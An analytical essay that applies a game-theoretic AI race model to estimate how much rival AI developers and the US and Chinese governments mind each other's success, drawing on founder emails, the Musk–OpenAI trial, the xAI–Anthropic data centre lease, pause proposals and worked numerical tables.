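The founders wrote all of these statements years before the lawsuit, so they were not trying to persuade a jury, but they had other reasons to exaggerate. In May 2015, for example, Altman was proposing a new AI project to a billionaire who was already worried about Google.

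Musk's 2016 email is better evidence of enmity because it includes a reason. He objected to what he called DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", fearing what DeepMind would do with an AI that worked. But his phrase "really bad news" could mean an enmity level (e) of 0.2 or 0.9.

At the trial, Musk traced OpenAI's origin to an argument with Page. He testified that when he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page said that would be fine as long as AI survived, then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. This is Musk's account of a private conversation, and he gave it while suing OpenAI.

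If the account is accurate, the two men disagreed about what counts as a disaster, whereas in the race model everyone agrees on this. Musk could consider an AI a disaster even if it did exactly what Page wanted. Musk's enmity toward Google (e) could then be as high as 1, even if he trusted its engineers completely. If Page was only being careless, Musk's objection was closer to distrust than to enmity.

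The founders also worried about concentrated power in general. Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more responsibly than Google and Facebook, according to evidence described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Musk recalled that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time, and that there was "no counterbalance".

### The fight over control in 2017

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had begun to fear one another. They agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to raise enough money, but Musk wanted to own most of the shares and be chief executive. OpenAI (2024) published many of their emails from that time in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

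In their message of 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman reminded Musk that he feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship". They wrote that they shared that fear, but that Musk's plan would let him become a dictator himself if he chose to. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd "had enough" and that discussions were over.

Sutskever and Brockman had also written that OpenAI's chance of success would be greatest if they joined forces with Musk. By objecting to his terms, they risked a lower chance of winning to avoid his control. Under the race model, this choice can give a rough comparison of their enmities.

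Suppose that OpenAI would win with probability P under Musk's control and q without him, that Google would win otherwise, and that every AI would be safe. Write e(M) for the founders' enmity toward a success controlled by Musk and e(G) for their enmity toward Google. Refusing Musk is worthwhile if:

e(M) > e(G) × (1 − q/P)

If Musk would have doubled OpenAI's chance of winning, q/P is 0.5, and the founders must have minded his control at least half as much as they would have minded a Google victory. If he would have made no difference, they could have refused him with almost no enmity.

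This probably overstates what they were prepared to lose, because they hoped Musk would stay on different terms. OpenAI also chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it. A week before the talks collapsed, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He proposed a board that would probably grow to 16 people, on which he would have a quarter of the influence. In its counterclaims, OpenAI quoted the words about initial control but not the rest of the sentence, though it acknowledged that the control might be short-term.

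The same message also criticizes Altman, which makes it more credible as a whole. Sutskever and Brockman told him they could not fully trust his judgment because "we don't understand your cost function", meaning what he was trying to achieve. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Nearly nine years later, Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility with testimony from Sutskever and other former OpenAI figures, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

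Testifying about the dispute in May 2026, Altman said, "We didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person," however good that person's intentions. He recalled a "hair-raising" moment when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control after his death, and Musk suggested that it might pass to his children (Fortune (2026)). Altman was defending himself in court, but the 2017 emails support his main point, since Sutskever and Brockman credited him with standing his ground over control.

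An objection to one-person control applies to any winner, including Altman. Someone who has this objection should mind a rival's success less if a strong board or an outside body can overrule the rival's leader. Changing how companies are governed might therefore reduce enmity between them even if their leaders remain on bad terms.

### "Better red than dead"

Brockman's January 2018 email comes closest to the choice that defines e. Earlier that day, Musk had told him that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure against Google. Brockman replied that OpenAI should communicate a "better red than dead" outlook and was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

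This reverses the slogan that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang feared officials might adopt in an AI race. Brockman preferred a rival's victory to a disaster, so his e was below 1. The email doesn't narrow the range much further, because someone who would accept a risk of disaster of at most 1%, or at most 30%, to beat Google could have written it.

Brockman was also thinking about OpenAI's reputation. He listed the outlook under "moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's "biggest tool", and he wanted to tell others about it. But he was writing privately to Musk, a donor who feared both Google and an AI disaster, so it is hard to say which answer would have pleased Musk more. The email also fits OpenAI's public promise, made later that year, to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI.

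### Altman and Amodei

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI until he left at the end of 2020. He and several colleagues founded Anthropic the next year, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how to develop AI safely. The companies have competed ever since, but the rivalry between their chief executives became much more public in 2026.

In February, Anthropic bought Super Bowl commercials that mocked advertising in chatbots, which OpenAI was planning to introduce. Altman called the commercials "clearly dishonest". He and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded insults soon afterwards during the dispute over Pentagon contracts.

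OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Anthropic have also funded opposing political groups. Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, which campaigns against strict state regulation of AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brockman donated his own money, so his donations are better evidence of his views than of OpenAI's.

Little of this shows how much either man would mind if the other succeeded safely. Soft drink companies also mock each other, and the political donations may reflect a disagreement about risk. A developer that thinks a disaster is likely will probably support stricter laws than one that thinks it is unlikely, even if each would be content for the other to win.

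### Enemies who do business

Musk attacked Anthropic in February 2026, calling it "misanthropic" and "evil". Three months later he leased it an entire data centre, as Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) recounted. The data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic badly needed them because demand for its products had grown much faster than it had planned for. Musk said that he "was impressed" after meeting Anthropic's senior leaders.

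Musk had commercial reasons for changing his mind. xAI had moved its training to a newer data centre, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was about to sell shares to the public. A paying tenant would make the older data centre, which was expensive and underused, look much better to investors. The lease also helped OpenAI's biggest competitor while Musk was fighting OpenAI in court, and one market researcher described the deal as a partnership against a common enemy.

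Suppose the lease raised Anthropic's chance of winning the race by five percentage points, of which four came from OpenAI and one from xAI, and that all three would build AI safely. Before counting the rent, Musk's expected payoff would change by:

0.04 × (his enmity toward OpenAI) − 0.05 × (his enmity toward Anthropic)

With an enmity of 0.6 toward OpenAI and 0.3 toward Anthropic, Musk would gain 0.009 from leasing the chips to Anthropic even if he charged nothing. If both enmities were 0.3, he would lose 0.003, and a modest rent would cover the loss. The companies did not disclose the terms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Without knowing the rent, an observer can't tell whether Musk leased the chips because he disliked OpenAI more than Anthropic or because he wanted the money.

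Musk also wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to take back the computing power if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, pointed out that Musk himself would presumably decide what counted as harm. A deal that is easy to reverse is a weaker sign of goodwill. This deal is better evidence about Anthropic, which must either have trusted Musk to keep the agreement or have needed the chips too badly to refuse.

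In a post that Willison quoted, Musk compared the lease to SpaceX launching hundreds of satellites for competitors "with fair terms and pricing". If SpaceX regularly sells to competitors, the lease is only weak evidence that Musk had become less hostile to Anthropic.

Musk's xAI has used OpenAI's technology despite the feud. When OpenAI's lawyer asked at the trial whether xAI had trained its models on answers from OpenAI's models, Musk replied "Partly" and called the practice common in the industry. American developers have treated similar copying by Chinese companies as a threat.

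Personal hostility can change much faster than a company's strategic position. Musk has called Altman a "liar" and a "swindler", and Altman has attributed Musk's behaviour to "insecurity", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). But Altman testified that he had once thought very highly of Musk. A new chief executive at OpenAI might sharply reduce Musk's enmity toward the company if his quarrel is mainly with Altman, but would make little difference if he mainly minds losing the race.

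### Do feuds make AI less safe?

The clearest effect of distrust between leaders has been more competitors. OpenAI's founders did not want to leave AI to Google, Anthropic's founders disagreed with OpenAI's leaders, and Musk founded xAI after failing to win control of OpenAI. In the version of the race model where nobody knows any team's capability, adding a team can reduce safety even if enmity stays the same.

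The table applies that model with an enmity of 0.5 and a capability weight of 1. The last column shows the expected payoff to OpenAI's founders, on a scale where their own certain, safe success is worth 1.

| Teams in the race | Safety level | Payoff to OpenAI's founders |
|---|---|---|
| Google alone | 1 | 0.50 |
| Google and OpenAI | 1 | 0.75 |
| Three teams | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Four teams | 0.50 | 0.31 |

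With these numbers, OpenAI's founders were right to enter the race if no third team followed, but would have been better off leaving AI to Google once one did. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic would say they started their companies to be more careful than the ones they distrusted. The model leaves out this possibility because all its teams have the same enmity and make the same choices.

Fear of a rival also made at least one leader want to go faster. In February 2016 Musk told his co-founders that DeepMind's chance of success was rising every year, and that OpenAI should "redouble" its efforts to recruit the best people and work with "a high sense of urgency". He added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". A leader who follows this rule will act as if the margin, Δ, were smaller than it is. An observer who used the true margin would overestimate enmity,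 as with the American bomb project.

However, a company can hire quickly without neglecting safety, and competition for a good reputation can encourage safety work. Brockman said in his 2018 email that he wanted OpenAI to put more effort into safety, partly to keep the moral high ground over other institutions.

The trial added little evidence on whether feuds make AI less safe, because the judge ruled that the risk of human extinction was outside its scope. To show such an effect, a researcher would need a case where a company shortened its tests or launched a model early, and messages where its leader named a particular rival as the reason. The founders' published emails are mostly about money, hiring and control.

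## Whether companies and states are hostile in the same way

A company that loses the AI race may go bankrupt, while a country that loses might have to take orders from another. Governments therefore seem likely to have higher enmity (e) toward their rivals than companies do. But e measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster, and a company's owners may think the two are almost equally bad. The available evidence isn't enough to tell which enmity is higher, partly because researchers have studied the two rivalries in different ways.

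### What the loser keeps

A company that comes second can still sell other products, and its staff can look for other jobs. Its owners may even profit from the winner's success, whereas governments can't buy shares in each other. Transformer reports that Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, so Microsoft would share in an OpenAI victory even if its own models fell behind.

What a losing state keeps depends on how powerful AI becomes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the winner could easily overcome its rivals' defences and stop their AI programmes by force. In that case, a loser keeps its sovereignty only if the winner allows it. Under a rival "replacement doctrine", AI takes over much of people's work but does not enable one country to defeat all the others, so a loser would remain secure.

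Some people who expect the winner to dominate suggest leaving the loser something. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share AI's peaceful benefits if China accepted limits on the technology. Such a promise would lower China's enmity if Beijing believed it.

These invented values show how the losses translate into e:

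| Competitor | Own success | Rival's safe success | Disaster | Enmity (e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Company | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Government that fears extinction | 100 | 20 | −300 | 0.20 |
| Company that fears extinction | 100 | 60 | −300 | 0.10 |
| Company that cares only about its share price | 100 | 5 | 0 | 0.95 |

Fear of extinction lowers both enmities by the same proportion, so the government's remains twice as high as the company's. But the company in the last row has the highest enmity, even though it bears no ill will toward anyone, because its shares would be worth almost nothing after either a rival's victory or a disaster.

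Real companies probably fall between these examples, since their owners and executives would also suffer in a disaster. Altman told *Fortune* in September 2026 that a 10% risk of an AI catastrophe was not acceptable (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). If he would refuse that risk even to prevent a rival's safe success, his e is below 0.1. But he was speaking about safety in general and did not say what he would do if he were about to lose.

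### Courts, careers and values

American companies can sue a partner that breaks a contract, but no court can force the United States or China to keep an AI agreement. States would have to rely on other penalties. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites proposals to use the threat of sabotage to sustain cooperation between the two countries. This difference in enforcement mainly affects whether rivals trust each other to keep an agreement, rather than their enmity.

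Antitrust law, however, may make it harder for companies to agree to pause AI development. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the features that would make a pause work, such as inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement. The companies could face triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

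Companies would be somewhat safer from a conspiracy charge if each signed a separate contract with the same auditor, who would tell them when to stop. The cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop when their models reached certain dangerous abilities, because the companies would then be obeying a law rather than conspiring. The US government could make a pause binding on American companies in this way, but no authority can make one binding on the US and Chinese governments.

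People also move between companies much more easily than between the two countries. Jacob Coxon, for example, worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic. An engineer who could get a job at the winning company has less to lose from its victory. Former employees also know how carefully a rival works, so their estimates of its safety, t, are more accurate, though not always higher. Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused it of gambling with people's lives and both companies of acting irresponsibly. Visa rules and Beijing's warning to AI leaders about travelling to the United States make such knowledge rarer between the two countries.

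Quarrels between companies can also end sooner than those between states. Musk called Anthropic "evil" but leased it a data centre three months later, while Washington's language about China has remained adversarial through several changes of president. Rival companies can merge, which is not a realistic option for the United States and China.

Differences in values could make a Chinese victory unwelcome to Americans even if the AI were perfectly safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that Altman and Amodei both say a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states. This belief directly raises e, because it concerns what the winner would do with an AI that worked.

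American developers disagree about values too. OpenAI's founders feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis or Musk, and Musk thought Larry Page did not care whether humans survived. Someone who mainly fears one person controlling AI might mind Musk's company winning as much as Alibaba winning.

### The evidence for each rivalry

The findings on the two rivalries hardly overlap:

| Evidence | American companies | The United States and China | Available for |
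|---|---|---|---|
| Rhetoric | No separate count of what companies say about each other | Washington lastingly adversarial from 2018, Beijing from 2019 | States only |
| Surveys | None asks one developer's staff how much they would mind another winning | 28% of Americans call China an enemy; 73% of Chinese people see the US as a security threat | States only |
| Event data | None | Worse relations after 2018 | States only |
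| Cooperation | Tests of each other's models; shared warnings | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | Both |
| Feuds | Lawsuits, insults and private emails about a rival's victory | No comparable private messages | Companies only |

The gaps exist partly because some competitors can be forced to reveal their records and others can't. Musk's lawsuit made OpenAI's early emails public, but no court can make Xi Jinping's advisers publish theirs. Governments do make many speeches and announcements, which are well suited to automatic counting.

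Cooperation is the only kind of evidence available for both companies and states, and it suggests that companies are less hostile to each other than states are. OpenAI and Anthropic published faults they found in each other's models, while neither government has opened a model to the other. But the two companies face the same attackers and regulators, so they had more to gain from cooperating than the governments did.

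Researchers could fill some of the gaps with little effort. They could use a language model to label what executives say about other companies, as researchers have labelled official documents. They could also list events between developers, scoring lawsuits as hostile and joint safety tests as friendly. Because every source so far covers different people or different acts, a researcher can't tell whether an email that calls a rival's victory "really bad news" shows more enmity than a poll in which 28% choose the word "enemy".

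### Are states much more hostile?

Those who think states are far more hostile than companies can point to the higher stakes. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the American companies to the five mafia families of *The Godfather*, fighting over a new market, but considers the geopolitical danger more serious. Ferguson argues that China has rational grounds to fear an American lead in AI. It might respond by taking control of the Taiwan Strait to secure the most advanced chips.

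A state that fears for its survival may also have strong reasons to cooperate. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that states put survival first and that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that a race would then bring a high risk of war or of losing control of the AI. They conclude that the two racing states face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather stop if it could be sure that the other would too.

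By contrast, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) places the companies in a prisoner's dilemma, which is a harsher label. Each side then does better by continuing, no matter what the other does, so reassurance alone can't stop the race. If both labels were right, the companies would find it harder to stop than the states would.

However, the companies' own statements fit a trust dilemma better. According to Felstead, Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic gives up little by promising this until the others accept, but if the promise is sincere, the main obstacle to its slowing down is a lack of trust.

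### Is the real race between American companies?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge has called the story that the United States and China are racing for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", according to Transformer. If he is right, the real race to AGI may be between companies, most of them American. The American companies have far more computing power than their Chinese counterparts, and they compete with each other for the same customers, investors and engineers.

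Beijing may not be racing to superintelligence, but companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek could be. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* describes Chinese developers as just as focused on superintelligence as American ones. Their best models were also close behind American models on benchmarks by October 2026.

In the race model, when everyone's capability is public, a leader can set its safety no higher than the lowest Δ/e among its rivals, where Δ is its lead over a rival and e is that rival's enmity. Chinese developers would not affect this limit if some other rival had a lower Δ/e than any of them.

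Suppose an American rival is 0.1 behind the leader and has an enmity of 0.2. Its limit on the leader's safety is 0.1/0.2, or 0.50. A Chinese developer is 0.3 behind and has an enmity of 0.8, so its limit is 0.3/0.8, or 0.38. Because the Chinese developer's limit is lower, it determines how much safety the leader gives up, even though the American rival is closer. If the Chinese developer fell to 0.5 behind, its limit would rise to 0.63 and the American rival would matter more.

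At these levels of enmity, the race is in practice between American companies only if the Chinese developer is more than four times as far behind the leader as the trailing American developer is. So evidence that American companies lead the race is not enough to show that their enmity toward each other is what makes it dangerous.

### Do the rivalries feed each other?

A different view is that the rivalry between companies and the rivalry between states can't be understood separately, because companies use the fear of China to fight regulation and domestic competitors, and governments support their own companies to beat foreign ones. According to Transformer, OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal. In August 2026 Zuckerberg called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals",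 as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often invoked competition and hostility between countries.

Governments respond by backing national champions. The AI Now Institute describes countries around the world trying to support their own AI industries and depend less on American companies. It argues that in the United States, this thinking helps make the largest companies seem too strategically important to fail. People also move between companies and government. Michael Kratsios, a senior technology official under Trump, had been a managing director at Scale AI, which sells AI to the Pentagon.

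If each rivalry does worsen the other, better relations between the two countries should make the companies less hostile to each other. Ferguson argues that an AI arms control agreement would reduce the need for "mafia-like behavior" by American companies. There is little evidence for this yet. Six American companies signed the White House safety accord four days after Xi left Washington in September 2026, and Zuckerberg had the idea for it at the state dinner for Xi. But public alarm about AI also peaked that month, so the timing is only weak evidence that better relations led to the accord.

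The idea that rivalries between companies and between states intensify each other explains the most evidence, including why companies that cooperate on safety also talk about beating China. But much of that evidence consists of what people said to win contracts or avoid rules, so it does not show how much the companies and the government changed each other's enmity toward their rivals.

### A hypothetical race with four developers

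A hypothetical race between two American and two Chinese developers can show what happens when enmity is unequal. No developer knows anyone's capability. Each has an enmity of 0.2 toward its domestic rival and 0.8 toward each foreign rival. The capability weight, μ, is 1.

A developer that cuts its safety slightly is equally likely to overtake any of its three rivals. Its incentive to cut safety therefore depends on its mean enmity toward them, (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or 0.6. Putting this into the basic formula gives a safety level of 1/(4 × 0.6), or 0.42, and a risk of disaster of 0.58.

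The table compares two ways to lower this risk, then repeats the calculation with the two enmities reversed.

| Change | Risk if e is 0.2 at home and 0.8 abroad | Risk if e is 0.8 at home and 0.2 abroad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Remove all enmity at home | 0.53 | 0 |
| Halve enmity abroad | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If enmity is higher between countries than between companies in the same country, complete peace between those companies barely reduces the risk, while halving enmity between the countries more than halves it. If enmity is higher between the companies, peace between them removes the risk entirely.

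These results follow from each developer having one rival at home and two abroad. Removing enmity at home helps more than halving it abroad whenever the enmity at home is higher. Someone choosing between a pact among companies and a treaty with China would therefore need to know which enmity is higher and which change is more achievable, but not the exact value of either enmity.

The example leaves out governments, which can order developers to speed up or stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the opposite simplification, modelling two states and leaving companies to later research. Neither approach can show what happens when a government and its own companies want different things.

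### When cooperation at one level affects the other

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share data to stop Chinese developers from copying their models. A common opponent can bring companies together without making the race safer. In the example with higher enmity abroad, suppose that a dispute over copying removed all enmity between developers in the same country but raised enmity abroad from 0.8 to 0.9. Mean enmity would still be 0.6, and the risk 0.58.

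Company leaders have also tried to improve relations between the two countries. In September 2026 Altman said that Trump and Xi would deserve a Nobel Peace Prize for an AI agreement (Ma, 2026, *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*). He proposed common rules for developing, testing and monitoring AI, with oversight by both countries or an international body. He accepted that each country feared the other getting superintelligence first, but argued that neither should risk losing control of AI to win.

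Altman gave up little by making this proposal, since nothing would change unless both governments agreed, and the rules would also bind OpenAI's Chinese competitors. Letting foreign inspectors into OpenAI would be much better evidence of low enmity. In the same interview, he hinted that American companies would soon agree on a safety plan of their own.

A day later, Amodei treated the two rivalries separately in a plan to slow AI development. As described by Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the plan had a step for each level:

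| Who takes part | Proposed action |
|---|---|
| Each company alone | Give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees |
| Companies in democracies | Agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress |
| Democratic and authoritarian governments | Coordinate as far as possible, with checks on compliance |

Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. If other companies believed the evaluators' reports, this could raise their trust in Anthropic's safety, t, but it would not show how much Anthropic minds losing.

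Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", and he wanted to block sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chinese state media called his proposal a ploy to delay China's AI development. In the United States, Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when its leader asked everyone to slow down. Hanley and Rao called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

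A leader in the AI race who asks for a slowdown may fear a disaster or want to keep the lead, and rivals can't easily tell which. Support from those further behind is better evidence of sincere concern. More than 1,200 people signed the summer 2026 open letter on pacing AI development, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). Meta was not leading the race, so a wish to protect a lead can hardly explain its chief scientist's signature.

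### Combining weak measures

Combining several weak measures can give a better estimate of e than any one of them, but researchers must first convert each to the same scale. For example, they could ask some officials the indifference question and see how their answers relate to what they say in speeches. Nobody has done this, so the numbers below are hypothetical.

Suppose four measures give these estimates of the American government's enmity toward China: 0.6 from newspaper language, 0.6 from event data, 0.3 from a survey of officials and 0.3 from acts of cooperation. The plain average is 0.45. But the first two measures rely on the same news reports, so they should count as one. The average of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 is 0.40.

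The range around this average depends on whether the measures tend to be wrong in the same direction. If each of k measures has a standard error of σ, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

standard error of the average = σ√[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Let σ be 0.2. If the three errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), the 95% range for e is about 0.17 to 0.63. If ρ is 0.5, the range is 0.08 to 0.72, and adding more measures with the same correlation could never narrow it to less than 0.28 on either side of the average. One new measure with unrelated errors would therefore narrow the range more than many new counts of newspaper articles.

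Even the combined estimate would leave the risk of disaster very uncertain. In the race with four developers, if enmity at home is 0.2, an enmity abroad between 0.08 and 0.72 gives a risk between 0 and 0.54.

Some evidence sets a limit on e and should not go into the average. Brockman's "better red than dead" email, for example, implies his enmity toward Google was below 1. Researchers could use this to rule out higher values for him, but not for Altman or Musk.

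A comparison of the two rivalries can be more accurate than either estimate alone. If an executive overstates every enmity by 0.1, the difference between their answers about an American and a Chinese rival will still be right. This works for a survey that asks the same person both questions, but not for public speeches, because an executive may exaggerate the danger from China to win a contract while being polite about an American partner.

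### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Many of the measures can count distrust as enmity, whether they record export controls, poll answers or a company's refusal to share a model. Averaging them would give an estimate that looks precise but measures something other than enmity.

Competitive pressure can also look like hostility. The strangers in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment often chose unsafe development even though they had no quarrel. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates a company's reasons for racing into impatience for rewards, the harm that a disaster would do to others, and the contest itself, which is the only one of the three that resembles enmity. An observer who attributed all of a company's haste to enmity would overestimate the enmity, and could make the same mistake with states.

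Political incentives can raise several measures of hostility at once. If companies warn about China to avoid regulation, politicians may repeat the warning, newspapers will report it and voters may mention it to pollsters. Measures based on rhetoric, news coverage and surveys would all rise, although they might reflect a single lobbying campaign.

Nearly all the measures also omit how bad a disaster would be, so they could all miss a fall in enmity caused by growing fear of AI, though the indifference question would detect that fall.
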